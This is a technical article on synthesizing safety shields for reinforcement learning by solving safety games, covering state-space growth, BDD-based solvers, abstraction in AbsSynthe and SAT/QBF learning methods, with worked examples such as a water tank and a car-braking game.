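# Computing safety shields for large state spaces: algorithms, tools and limits

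## Shields, safety games and why the game grows so fast

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, and over time it comes to favour actions that lead to more reward. The agent has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and it can learn from a penalty for crashing only after it has crashed. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces the agent's actions so that the whole system satisfies a formal safety specification, both in training and in use. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems (hardware or software that continually responds to inputs), and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). In their method, a program computes the shield before the agent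 takes its first step by solving a game between the agent's side and the environment. A system can therefore have such a shield only if its game is small enough for a program to solve.

A shield can be placed before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it lets safe choices through and replaces unsafe ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*, calls these pre-shielding and post-shielding. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, and several common ones, including deep Q-learning, have versions that do. Post-shielding works even on an already trained agent that has no access to the shield, but it can slow exploration, and it obscures which action earned the reward unless the reward goes to the action the environment executed. Both need nearly the same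 computation. It produces an action mask for each state, which is the set of actions the shield allows there.

### What goes in and what comes out

One input is the safety specification, a requirement for which every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can fix. Examples are "the tank never falls below one litre" and "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Engineers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Standard procedures translate the formulas into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the observation and action at each step, updates its state, and enters an error state as soon as a rule is broken. Its states store the history needed to check the rules, such as how long ago the valve last moved.

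The other input is a model of the environment, which is also an automaton. It must allow everything the real environment can do and may allow more. It doesn't need probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to safety, such as temperature and the position of the target in the overview's delivery drone example.

The two automata form a safety game, a two-player game in which the system tries to stay in safe states forever and the environment tries to force it out. This is a product game because each of its states pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the environment model. In each round, the environment chooses an observation $l$, the system chooses an action $a$, and both automata take one step on the pair $(l, a)$. The winning region $W$ is the set of states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does.

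Solving the game means finding $W$, usually by working backwards from the error states. The solver repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the play into the set collected so far, and stops when there are no new states to add. The states outside this set form $W$. From the system's side, each round computes a controllable predecessor, which consists of the states from which the system can force the next state into a given set. In the states added along the way, no error has happened yet, but the agent can no longer rule one out. Alshiekh and colleagues compare them to the stretch of road before a cliff where it is too late to brake.

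Once $W$ is known the mask is easy to read off. In game state $g$, after observation $l$, the shield allows

$$\lambda(g,l) = \{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta$ is the transition function of the game. This is a test of a single step. All the foresight is in $W$.

Alshiekh and colleagues (2017), in the longer preprint of the same work, prove that shields of this form enforce the specification and interfere as little as possible. From every state in $W$, and for every observation, at least one action leads back into $W$, so the shield can always offer an action and the specification holds. For any action the shield removes, they construct an environment that agrees with the model and with everything observed so far, and in which taking that action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does later. Both results depend on the model. If the environment does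 something the model excludes, the guarantee no longer holds, and a model that permits too much makes the shield stricter than the real system requires. If the initial state lies outside $W$, no shield exists for that specification and model.

### The water tank

The worked example in Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is shut. Outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The controller can only open or shut the valve, and it must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The agent is meant to learn how to save heating energy, but the game does not include that goal.

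The specification automaton has six states besides its error state. In one, the valve has been shut long enough to be opened, and in another, it has been open long enough to be shut. The other four cover the seconds in between, when the rule fixes the next action. The automaton accepts levels from 1 to 99 litres. The environment model has 100 states besides an error state, one for each litre of water.

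Six times 100 gives 600 pairs. With both error states included, the full product would have 7 × 101 = 707, but the failures don't all need separate states. Alshiekh and colleagues merge every pair in which the specification has failed into a single error state, and every pair in which the environment has departed from the model into a single "paradise" state, which the system wins by definition. That makes 602 states. The paradise state counts as a win because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. If the level drops faster than the model permits, the model is wrong, and counting such plays as losses would forbid actions for no good reason.

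Most of the 602 states are winning. The losing ones show how the backward computation works. Suppose the valve has been open for a while and the level is between 3 and 4 litres. If the agent closes the valve, it must stay closed for three seconds, and in the worst case the level drops to between 2 and 3 litres, then to between 1 and 2, then below 1, which violates the specification. The two intermediate states are losing because the valve rule allows only "close" there. The state before the valve closes is still winning because the agent can leave the valve open, so the shield masks "close" and allows "open" in that state.

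The same reasoning gives a rule for a full tank. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second, with no outflow, add 6 litres. The highest level the automaton accepts is 99, and 93 + 6 = 99, so the shield does not let the agent open the valve above level 93. At the low end, 1 + 3 = 4, so when the water runs low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Solving the game produces both thresholds, which are not written in the specification.

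### How the numbers multiply

The game has only 602 states because there is only one tank. If one shield covers two such tanks with separate valves, there are 600 × 600 = 360,000 combinations of live states. With three tanks, there are 216 million.

One source of growth is the specification, the first factor in the product. When it contains several properties, one automaton has to track them all, so $k$ properties with $q$ states each give up to $q^k$ combinations. For the six-state valve rule applied to ten valves, that bound is $6^{10}$, or 60,466,176, before counting the water levels in the model. Rules without memory need far fewer states. A rule that only forbids certain observations needs one state plus the error state, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, so the shield is about as large as the environment model.

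The size of an environment model multiplies in the same way with every variable and every agent. Another example in the preprint is a robot that moves north, south, east or west on a 9 × 9 grid. If $n$ robots share such a grid, a shield for all of them has to distinguish up to $81^n$ joint positions and check $4^n$ joint actions in each.

| Robots | Positions | Joint actions | Position–action pairs |
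|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 4 | 324 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 16 | 104,976 |
| 3 | 531,441 | 64 | 34,012,224 |
| 4 | 43,046,721 | 256 | 11,019,960,576 |
| 5 | 3,486,784,401 | 1,024 | about 3.6 trillion |

According to the overview in *Communications of the ACM*, the best current shielding methods handle environments with billions of states, and real applications may need far more. Five robots on a board smaller than a Go board already produce billions of states, even before taking the product with a specification that has memory.

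These figures are upper bounds, and sometimes loose ones. The 9 × 9 grid has four cells with bombs, and one rule forbids the robot from staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. An automaton for this rule tracks a count of zero, one or two steps, which gives 3 × 81 = 243 pairs of cell and count. A single robot can reach at most 77 + 8 = 85 of them, because the count is always zero on the 77 cells without bombs and either one or two on the four cells with bombs. For four robots, the upper bound is about 3.5 billion combinations, of which at most about 52 million are reachable. A solver that builds only the reachable combinations has far fewer to process, but $85^n$ is still exponential in the number of robots $n$.

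### Linear and exponential at once

The complexity of deciding whether the system can win a safety game from the initial states depends on how the input describes the game. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (Bloem, Egly and colleagues, 2016) reports that the problem is solvable in linear time if the input lists the game graph explicitly, with a vertex for each state and an edge for each transition, but EXPTIME-complete if the input describes the game symbolically, by formulas over Boolean variables. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time $2^{p(n)}$, where $n$ is the length of the input and $p$ is some polynomial. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, because every other problem in it can be translated into them in polynomial time.

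The linear bound comes from careful bookkeeping in the backward computation. If each round is split into two half-steps, every vertex belongs to one player. An environment vertex is lost for the system as soon as one of its successors is lost, while a system vertex is lost only when all of its successors are. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes how to avoid searching the whole graph again after every change by keeping a counter at each vertex where all successors matter. When a vertex becomes lost, the solver follows its incoming edges backwards and lowers the counters at their other ends. A vertex whose counter reaches zero is lost too. The solver handles each edge at most once, so the total work is $O(m)$, where $m$ is the number of edges. The last column of the table therefore matters as much as the second, because even a linear-time algorithm has to look at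 every move.

For the symbolic case, one half of the proof is simple. A circuit with $n$ memory bits has up to $2^n$ states, one for each setting of the bits, as *AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) explains. A solver can write out the graph and run the linear algorithm on it, which takes time exponential in the length of the circuit's description. The other half shows that no algorithm does fundamentally better in the worst case. EXPTIME is also the class of problems that an alternating machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The steps of such a machine branch into "there is a choice such that" and "for every choice". A game in Boolean variables can imitate this machine. The variables hold the contents of its memory, the system player makes the "there is" choices and the environment player makes the "for every" choices. EXPTIME provably contains problems that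 no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so no such algorithm can solve its complete problems either. This result does not depend on an open conjecture, as the hardness of NP-complete problems does.

Both results are true, but one measures running time against the size of the graph and the other against the length of its written description. One robot's position on the 9 × 9 grid fits into seven bits, and four robots' positions fit into 28. The rules for those 28 bits take up perhaps a page, but they describe a graph with 43 million positions. One more bit adds a line to the page and can double the graph. A solver that runs in time linear in the size of the graph is therefore exponential in the length of the description, which is what engineers start from.

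EXPTIME-completeness is a worst-case result, however, and methods can still exploit the structure of particular games. One approach is to represent sets of states compactly instead of listing them. Bloem and colleagues give the example of the numbers from 0 to 65,535, written in 16 bits. A list of the even ones has 32,768 entries, whereas the formula "the lowest bit is false" describes the same set with one variable. Another approach is to split the game. *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) breaks the error condition into several smaller conditions and solves a sub-game for each, using only the variables on which that condition depends. The system must win every sub-game to win the whole game, but winning them separately is not enough, because an action that is safe in one may lose another. The intersection of the partial solutions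 therefore overestimates the set of winning states, and further solving on the full game is needed to correct it. A third approach is to solve only part of the game, such as the states within a few steps of the current one, or to require safety only over a limited horizon. The shield then usually cannot guarantee safety for ever.

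## Solving the safety game with binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents a Boolean function. A solver can use one to store a set of game states, so it never has to visit the states one by one. This solver computes the same winning region as an explicit-state solver, but it starts with a single diagram for all the safe states and shrinks that set with operations on whole diagrams.

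A small braking game illustrates each step of the solution. One car follows another at a distance $d$ from 0 to 7 and a speed $v$ from 0 to 3. In each round, the environment first moves the lead car forward by $i = 0$ or $i = 1$. The controller of the following car then brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates, changing $v$ by −1, 0 or +1 within its range to a new speed $v'$. The cars crash if $d - v' + i$ is negative. Otherwise, the new distance is $d' = \min(7, d - v' + i)$. Excluding crashes, the game has 8 × 4 = 32 states.

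### From states to diagrams

Three bits $d_2, d_1, d_0$ hold the distance and two bits $v_1, v_0$ hold the speed. A sixth bit $e$ records an error and, once set, stays at 1. The environment's move takes one bit. The controller has three moves and needs two bits, $a$ for accelerating and $b$ for braking, with both at 0 for keeping speed. In this encoding, meaningless combinations such as $a = b = 1$ or accelerating at speed 3 set the error bit, so they never help the controller.

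The transition relation $T(x,i,c,x')$ is a single formula that encodes the rules of the game. It is true when the moves $i$ and $c$ lead from state $x$ to state $x'$. Here it has 15 variables: six bits for the current state, one for the environment's move, two for the controller's move and six for the next state. A formula over the six state bits alone represents the set of states that make it true. The formula $\neg e$ represents the safe states. Joining two formulas with "and" intersects their sets, joining them with "or" unites the sets, and applying "not" to a formula gives the complement of its set.

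A BDD stores such a formula as a graph with a root and two end points, 0 and 1. Every node except the end points has a variable and two outgoing edges, one for each of its values. To test a state, a program starts at the root and follows the edges that match the state's bits. If it arrives at 1, the state belongs to the set. The variables appear in the same order on every path. The BDD library merges identical subgraphs and drops any node whose two edges lead to the same node.

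Under these rules, each function has exactly one diagram for a given variable order. Bloem and colleagues note in their 2016 article on satisfiability-based synthesis that libraries keep all formulas in one shared graph, so two formulas are equivalent exactly when they have the same root node. A solver can therefore check in constant time whether two sets of billions of states are equal.

### The controllable predecessor and the loop

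For a set of states $F$, the controllable predecessor is

$$\mathrm{Pre}(F) = \forall i\;\exists c, x' : T(x,i,c,x') \wedge F(x').$$

The controllable predecessor of $F$ contains every state in which the controller can answer each environment move with an action that leads into $F$. The quantifier order is $\forall i\, \exists c$ because the controller sees $i$ before it acts. If $\exists c$ came first, a single action would have to work for both values of $i$, which is harder in general. The order does not affect the winning region of the braking game, because $i = 0$ is the worse case for every action.

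BDDs suit games mainly because BDD libraries can eliminate quantifiers. To compute $\exists y : G$, the library sets $y$ to 1 in one copy of $G$ and to 0 in another, then joins the results with "or". For $\forall y : G$, it joins them with "and".

In the loop that Bloem and colleagues give as the textbook method, the solver starts with $F$ as the set of safe states and repeatedly replaces $F$ by $F \wedge \mathrm{Pre}(F)$ until $F$ no longer changes. If an initial state drops out of $F$, the solver stops and reports that the system cannot win. Otherwise the final $F$ is the winning region $W$.

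In the braking game, the first pass removes the states from which the controller cannot avoid a crash in the next step. At $(d,v) = (0,2)$, even braking gives $v' = 1$, and if the car ahead stands still, the new distance would be −1. The states (0,3) and (1,3) are removed for the same reason. At (2,3) the controller can avoid an immediate crash by braking, but this leads to (0,2), which is no longer in $F$. The second pass therefore removes (2,3), and the third removes nothing.

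| Pass | Removed | States left | Condition for staying in $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 32 | $\neg e$ |
| 1 | (0,2), (0,3), (1,3) | 29 | $\neg e$, and $d \ge 1$ at speed 2, $d \ge 2$ at speed 3 |
| 2 | (2,3) | 28 | $\neg e$, and $d \ge 1$ at speed 2, $d \ge 3$ at speed 3 |
| 3 | none | 28 | unchanged |

The last condition amounts to $d \ge v(v-1)/2$, where the right-hand side is the distance the car covers while braking to a halt, $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1$. With a top speed of $V$ and a large enough distance range, the loop would need $V - 1$ passes that remove states, because each braking step takes the car to a state removed one pass earlier.

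In bits, the winning region is

$$W = \neg e \wedge \big(\neg v_1 \vee d_2 \vee (v_0 \wedge d_1 \wedge d_0) \vee (\neg v_0 \wedge (d_1 \vee d_0))\big).$$

With the variable order $e, v_1, d_2, v_0, d_1, d_0$, its diagram has seven decision nodes, a small saving over a list of 28 states. If the distance ran from 0 to 1,023 instead, the list would grow to 4,092 states, while the diagram would gain one node for each of the seven extra distance bits, for a total of 14.

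Most competition tools run the loop from the environment's side, as in the water tank example. In each pass they compute the uncontrollable predecessor, $\exists i\,\forall c\,\exists x' : T \wedge S(x')$, where $S$ is the set of states found to be lost so far. Both loops give the same answer because the environment can force the play out of $F$ from exactly those states where the controller cannot force it into $F$.

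### Reading off the action mask

An action belongs to the mask if the state it leads to lies in $W$. At distance 3 and speed 2, the three actions have these results:

| Action | $v'$ | Next state if $i = 0$ | Next state if $i = 1$ | In $W$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | (2,1) | (3,1) | yes |
| Keep speed | 2 | (1,2) | (2,2) | yes |
| Accelerate | 3 | (0,3) | (1,3) | no |

The mask therefore contains braking and keeping speed, whatever the car ahead does. In other states, the mask depends on $i$. At (5,2), for example, accelerating leads to the lost state (2,3) if the car ahead stands still, but to the winning state (3,3) if it moves.

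At run time, the shield can compute the next state for each action and check whether it is in $W$ by following one path through the diagram of $W$. A path has at most one node per state bit, here six, so each lookup is fast even when the diagram is large. The solver can also build a single diagram for all masks, over the state, the environment's move and the action.

A synthesis tool that outputs a finished controller needs a further step to choose one action for each situation. In the standard method that Bloem and colleagues describe, the tool handles the control bits one at a time. For each bit, it computes the situations in which the bit may be 1 and those in which it may be 0. Where only one value is possible, the function for that bit must return it. Elsewhere, the tool picks whichever value keeps the formula small. A shield placed before the agent can skip this step because it is meant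 to give the agent all the safe actions. A shield placed after the agent needs to choose a single action only when it replaces the agent's own.

### Variable order

The size of a BDD can depend heavily on the order of its variables. Take a railway line with $n$ level crossings, where $a_k$ means that a train is approaching crossing $k$ and $b_k$ that its barrier is up. The unsafe states are

$$(a_1 \wedge b_1) \vee (a_2 \wedge b_2) \vee \dots \vee (a_n \wedge b_n).$$

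In the order $a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \dots$ the diagram has $2n$ decision nodes, because after each pair either the state is already unsafe or only the remaining crossings matter. In the order $a_1, \dots, a_n, b_1, \dots, b_n$ it has $2^{n+1} - 2$ decision nodes, because each of the $2^n$ patterns of approaching trains leaves a different condition on the barriers, and each condition needs its own subgraph. For 10 crossings, the first order gives 20 nodes and the second gives 2,046. For 20 crossings, the counts are 40 and 2,097,150.

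The same effect occurs in transition relations. If $n$ bits keep their value in a step, the decision diagram for this condition needs $3n$ nodes when each bit is next to its next-state copy in the variable order, and $3 \cdot 2^n - 3$ when all the copies come last.

Finding a good order is hard. Bloem and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-complete to compute an order whose diagram is within a given factor of the smallest possible size. Libraries therefore use heuristics and rearrange the variables while the solver runs, which is called dynamic reordering. Sifting, a common heuristic, moves one variable through every position, leaves it where the diagrams were smallest, and then does the same with the next variable. Window heuristics try all arrangements of two, three or four neighbouring variables.

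Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues (2015) found in *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)*, a report on an annual contest for synthesis tools, that BDD solvers spent most of their time on diagram operations, particularly reordering. They report that solvers without reordering are usually not competitive. Some tools also delete diagrams as soon as they no longer need them, which saves both memory and time because the reordering procedure would otherwise keep analysing them.

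No single variable-reordering heuristic is best for every game. *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016) describes a configuration of the solver AbsSynthe that ran four copies of the same algorithm in parallel. The copies differed only in how they reordered variables. One used sifting, and the other three used windows of two, three and four variables.

### Avoiding one large transition relation

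The diagram for $T$ is often much larger than the diagrams for the sets in the loop, because it ties all the current and next-state bits together. A solver can avoid building it. In a circuit, each next-state bit is a function of the current state and the two moves, so the solver can store one diagram per bit. This is a partitioned transition relation. In the braking game, two of the six functions are

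$$v_0' = v_0 \oplus a \oplus b, \qquad v_1' = v_1 \oplus \big((a \wedge v_0) \vee (b \wedge \neg v_0)\big),$$

where $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two". The low speed bit flips whenever the speed changes. The high bit flips when the speed goes from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1.

The solver computes a controllable predecessor by replacing each state bit in the diagram of $F$ with the function for its next value. If $f$ is the list of these functions, the formula becomes $\forall i\,\exists c : F(f(x,i,c))$. It contains no next-state bits, so it has 9 variables instead of 15. In the first pass of the braking game, $F$ is $\neg e$, so the solver needs only the function for the error bit. It uses the other functions in later passes, when the speed and distance bits appear in $F$.

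Some bits only store another variable's value from the previous step, for example a bit for "the valve was open a second ago". For these, the solver can swap one variable for another, which takes less computation than inserting a whole diagram. This technique is called direct substitution in the competition reports. Jacobs and colleagues list it, along with reordering and partitioned relations, as one of three techniques that seemed crucial in 2014. A year later, all three BDD solvers in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) used all three.

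Brenguier and colleagues, who wrote AbsSynthe, observe that partitioning works well when the transition relation is large and the loop finishes after a few passes. When the loop takes many passes, it is often quicker to build the full relation once and reuse it in each pass.

A solver that uses the full relation can still avoid building the diagram of $T \wedge F(x')$, which may be far larger than what remains after eliminating $x'$. CUDD, the BDD library that all the BDD solvers in the 2014 contest used, has an operation that does this by combining the conjunction and the elimination. To benefit from this operation, the entrant Simple BDD Solver moved the test for an immediate error outside the quantifier over $x'$, leaving only the conjunction of $T$ with the current set inside. Its developers reported a speed-up from this change, but other tools did about as well without it. The whole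 solver, including the parser, came to just over 300 lines of code, because CUDD provides most of the functions it needs.

### Abstraction and refinement in AbsSynthe

If the exact game is too large, a solver can ignore some of its bits. An abstraction groups states that agree on the remaining bits and treats each group as one state. A move from one group to another exists if it exists for at least one member, so the next state in the abstract game can be uncertain. AbsSynthe therefore computes two sets of lost states, a larger one that resolves this uncertainty in the environment's favour and a smaller one that resolves it in the controller's favour. The real set of lost states contains the smaller set and is contained in the larger one.

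In the braking game, suppose the solver hides $d_0$, the lowest distance bit. It can then distinguish only the distance groups 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7. At distance 0–1 and speed 3, every action causes a crash from either distance if the car ahead stands still. These two states, (0,3) and (1,3), make up the smaller set. At distance 0–1 and speed 2, braking causes a crash from distance 0 but not from distance 1, so this group belongs only to the larger set. The larger set also includes distance 2–3 at speed 3, because braking there leads to distance 0–1 at speed 2. It has six states in total, the four that are actually lost plus (1,2) and (3,3).

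Brenguier and colleagues build these two sets into a loop:

1. AbsSynthe begins with no individual state bits visible. It distinguishes only the initial state, the states known to be lost, and the states that might occur while the environment follows a winning plan.
2. It computes the smaller set. If the initial state is in it, the environment wins and the search ends.
3. It computes the larger set. If the initial state is outside it, the controller wins and the search ends.
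4. If neither test settles the matter, it narrows the search. Any winning plan for the environment has to keep the play inside the larger set, so AbsSynthe discards every environment move to which the controller has a reply that is certain to leave the set. It also discards all states that the remaining moves cannot reach. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until this removes nothing more.
5. It computes one exact predecessor step from the smaller set. If this adds no state, the controller wins.
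6. Otherwise it adds what it has learned to the known lost states, makes one more bit visible and returns to step 2. It prefers bits whose next value depends on bits that are already visible.

The procedure must end, because after enough rounds every bit is visible and the abstract game is the real one.

Tools could enter the contest even if they decided only whether the controller wins from the initial state, but a shield needs more than that. For example, if the following car starts at rest at distance 7, the controller wins even in the coarsest abstraction, because the car can stay where it is. This answer is correct but almost useless for building masks. A shield based on the complement of the larger set, rather than on $W$, would be safe but too strict. With $d_0$ hidden, it would forbid keeping speed at (3,2) when the car ahead stands still, because (1,2) counts as lost. To recover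 the exact winning region, AbsSynthe still runs the ordinary loop on the full game, but abstraction gives it a head start by letting it begin with everything outside the smaller set.

In 2014, Brenguier and colleagues found that the plain loop with a partitioned relation was faster than abstraction on most of the benchmarks they tried. They suggest this was partly because the benchmarks were low-level circuits that no longer showed the structure of the original design. Abstraction did better on a family of counters, in which the environment can advance a counter and the controller must reset it at the right moment.

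In 2016 the developers replaced AbsSynthe's abstraction algorithm with the one from Simple BDD Solver. Both sequential configurations they entered in the 2018 contest used abstraction. *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2019) describes these as AbsSynthe's best-performing configurations from the year before.

### Large diagrams and long loops

One reason BDD solvers fail is that some functions have no small diagram under any variable order. Multiplication is the standard example. Bloem and colleagues report that for two $n$-bit numbers, at least one bit of the product needs a diagram with at least $2^{n/8}$ nodes, whatever the variable order. The solver may therefore run out of memory while it is still building the functions for the next state.

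The lower bound is weak for small numbers. At 12 bits it is below three nodes, yet no BDD solver in the 2014 contest finished the multiplier benchmarks of size 12 and above within the 5,000-second limit. The diagrams evidently grow much faster than the bound.

Multiplication can make the diagrams large even when it does not appear in the rules. The braking game's rules only add and subtract, but its winning region, $d \ge v(v-1)/2$, contains a product. This is harmless with two speed bits, but with wide numbers the diagrams could start small and grow large as the loop approaches $W$.

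The other reason is the number of passes. Suppose that in the first step the controller can cancel an alarm. If it doesn't, an $n$-bit timer starts, nobody can stop it, and an error occurs when it overflows. Every state with a running timer is lost, but the backward loop finds these states one timer value at a time, starting from the highest, which takes $2^n$ passes. The diagrams stay tiny throughout, because "the timer is at least $k$" needs at most one node per timer bit. With 30 bits there are 1,073,741,824 passes, which would take more than 12 days at a thousand passes per second.

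The last of these passes is necessary because it removes the state with timer value 0, which "Do not cancel" leads to. If the solver stopped earlier, the mask for the first step would still allow this fatal action.

With the timer bits hidden, the solver finishes this game almost at once. A running timer might overflow, so all running states enter the larger lost set after one pass, and the controller wins by cancelling the alarm. Brenguier and colleagues give a similar explanation for their counters, which have an enormous number of reachable states but a simple winning strategy. Abstraction helps much less if the outcome depends on the counter's exact value, because the solver then has to make most of the counter's bits visible again.

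### Which shield tools used BDDs

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) presented the first shield synthesizer in *Shield Synthesis*. They wrote it in Python and based it partly on BDDs, using the CUDD library. It was a proof of concept for hardware designs and had no model of an environment. The user supplied several safety automata, and the tool built a shield that corrects the design's outputs for at most $k$ consecutive steps after a violation. The tool started with $k = 1$ and increased $k$ until it found a shield or reached a bound set by the user.

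Two parts of the computation were not symbolic. The tool combined the automata into a product state by state. It also listed sets of automaton states explicitly, because after a wrong output the shield has to track every correct output the design might have been meant to give. An automaton with $r$ states has up to $2^r$ such sets. The tool used BDDs for the remaining steps, including solving the game.

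The number of automaton states was a poor predictor of running time. For one combination of rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection, the tool needed 0.1 seconds with 12 states, 3 inputs and 3 outputs. For another combination with the same number of states and inputs but 7 outputs, it had no result after an hour. In other tests, it took 33 seconds for an automaton with 259 states and 377 seconds for one with 18. Bloem and colleagues expected real sets of critical properties to be smaller than those that failed, and they had not yet optimised the tool for speed.

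Less has been published on the use of BDDs to compute shields for reinforcement learning. Alshiekh and colleagues cite the 2015 work for solving the game but name neither BDDs nor a library. Their running times don't show whether they used BDDs. The water tank shield took less than a second, but an explicit-state solver can also easily handle a game with 602 states. SCOTS, which computes controllers for continuous systems on a grid, stores sets of states as BDDs, but its developers built it for complete controllers, not shields.

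## Solving the safety game with SAT, QBF and IC3-style solvers

A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Modern solvers handle industrial problems with millions of variables. They have largely displaced BDDs in model checking, which tests whether a finished system can break its specification. A system can do so if some inputs lead from an initial state to an error. This is purely a question of whether such a state and inputs exist, and existence questions are the only kind a SAT solver can decide.

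In a safety game, a state is lost if there is an environment move after which every action leads to a lost state. BDD libraries can eliminate both quantifiers, but a plain SAT query can express only the "there is", not the "every". All entrants in the 2014 and 2015 synthesis competitions used BDDs, except the tool that Bloem and colleagues submitted.

Games also rule out treating error states separately. A model checker can do this because a state that can reach $A$ or $B$ can reach $A$ or can reach $B$. In a game, the environment may be able to force the play into one of the two without being able to choose which. In the braking game (two cars, distance $d$, speed $v$), the state (2,3) is lost for this reason. If the car ahead stands still, braking leads to the lost state (0,2) and any other action leads to an immediate error, so the controller can avoid either outcome but not both. Bloem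 and colleagues describe the same effect for the sets that the system can force, and say this is why some ideas from model checking do not carry over to games.

### Learning the winning region clause by clause

*SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs* (Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl, 2013) replaces the universal quantifier with two competing SAT solvers. The method, which the 2016 article refines, is a form of query learning, in which a learner proposes a formula and corrects it whenever a teacher supplies a counterexample.

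The formula $F$ describes a set that always contains the winning region $W$. It is a conjunction of clauses, where a clause is an "or" of literals and a literal is a variable or its negation. $F$ starts as the set of safe states, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The first solver looks for a state $x$ in $F$, an environment move $i$ and an action that together lead out of $F$. This makes $(x,i)$ a suspect, since another action might still save the controller.
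2. The second solver takes $x$ and $i$ as given and looks for an action that stays in $F$.
3. If it finds one, the pair is harmless. The algorithm adds a clause to a second formula, $U$, so that the first solver does not propose the pair again.
4. If it finds none, $x$ is lost. The algorithm adds a clause to $F$ that excludes $x$.
5. When the first solver finds no more suspects, $F$ equals $W$.

Steps 3 and 4 use unsatisfiable cores to exclude many states at once, since excluding them one at a time would be no better than listing them. In step 4 the second solver has proved that the literals describing $x$ contradict the rest of its formula. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of those literals that is enough for the contradiction. To make the core minimal, the program tries dropping each literal in turn and keeps only those needed for the contradiction. Each dropped literal doubles the number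 of states the description covers, and the second solver's proof applies to all of them that are still in $F$.

Here is one possible run on the braking game, where $F$ starts as $\neg e$, "no error so far":

| Suspect | Saving action | Facts that suffice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), $i=0$ | brake | speed 2, odd distance | $U$ rules out 8 pairs |
| (0,3), $i=0$ | none | speed 3, distance 0 or 1 | $F$ loses (0,3) and (1,3) |
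| (0,2), $i=0$ | none | speed 2 or 3, distance 0 | $F$ loses (0,2) |
| (2,3), $i=0$ | none | speed 3, distance 0 or 2 | $F$ loses (2,3) |

In the second row, the literals for (0,3) are $v_1, v_0, \neg d_2, \neg d_1, \neg d_0$. Without $\neg d_0$ they also cover (1,3), where every action also causes an error, so $\neg d_0$ can be dropped. Without $v_0$ they would also cover (1,2), where braking works, so $v_0$ has to stay. The other three literals have to stay for similar reasons. The remaining four literals form the core, and its negation is the new clause, $\neg v_1 \vee \neg v_0 \vee d_2 \vee d_1$. In the last row the core also covers (0,3), which is harmless because that state is no longer in $F$.

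After these four rows the formula is

$$F = \neg e \wedge (\neg v_1 \vee \neg v_0 \vee d_2 \vee d_1) \wedge (\neg v_1 \vee d_2 \vee d_1 \vee d_0) \wedge (\neg v_1 \vee \neg v_0 \vee d_2 \vee d_0).$$

This is already the winning region, but the algorithm has not yet proved it. The first solver finds suspect states such as (3,2), where accelerating leaves $F$ if the car ahead stands still. The second solver finds a safe action for each of them, and $U$ grows until no suspect states remain.

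A state can have several minimal cores. For (0,3), the program could instead have kept $\neg d_0$ and dropped $v_0$, which gives the clause from the third row. Adding both clauses would have removed the three states that the BDD loop removes in its first pass. Bloem and colleagues tried collecting all minimal cores in the QBF version of their method. This sped up some benchmarks and slowed down others, so they leave it off by default.

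### What clauses are good and bad at

The size of a set of clauses does not depend on a variable order. For the level crossings in the previous section, the safe states satisfy $(\neg a_1 \vee \neg b_1) \wedge \dots \wedge (\neg a_n \vee \neg b_n)$, which has $n$ clauses of two literals each. A BDD for the same set grows exponentially with $n$ under a bad variable order.

Other sets are smaller as BDDs. The condition "an even number of the $n$ switches is on" has a BDD with $2n-1$ decision nodes, but needs $2^{n-1}$ clauses, because each clause can exclude only one combination. For 20 switches, the BDD has 39 decision nodes, while the clause form has 524,288 clauses.

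Learning doesn't shorten long chains either. In the timer game, the SAT version removes one timer value per counterexample, so an $n$-bit timer requires $2^n$ counterexamples, which is also the number of passes the BDD loop needs.

### Keeping the solvers' knowledge

SAT solvers answer a series of similar queries faster if each query only adds clauses to the one before, because everything the solver has deduced remains valid. The second solver's formula grows this way, but the first solver's formula contains $\neg F$ for the next state, and $\neg F$ becomes weaker whenever $F$ gains a clause.

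Bloem and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping an older copy of $F$, called $G$. The first solver looks for steps from $F$ to states outside $G$. If it finds no suspects, the algorithm accepts this as proof only when $G$ and $F$ are equal. If they differ, it sets $G$ to the current $F$, empties $U$ and searches again.

The braking game shows why that last check matters. If the first solver returns (2,3) early, the second solver finds braking as a response, which leads to (0,2), and $U$ then blocks the pair. Once (0,2) is removed from $F$, braking is no longer a valid response, but $U$ keeps the first solver from returning (2,3) again until the next refresh.

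### QBF queries and quantifier expansion

A QBF solver accepts both kinds of quantifier, so it can find a lost state in one query:

$$\exists x, i\;\forall c\;\exists x' : F(x) \wedge T(x,i,c,x') \wedge \neg F(x').$$

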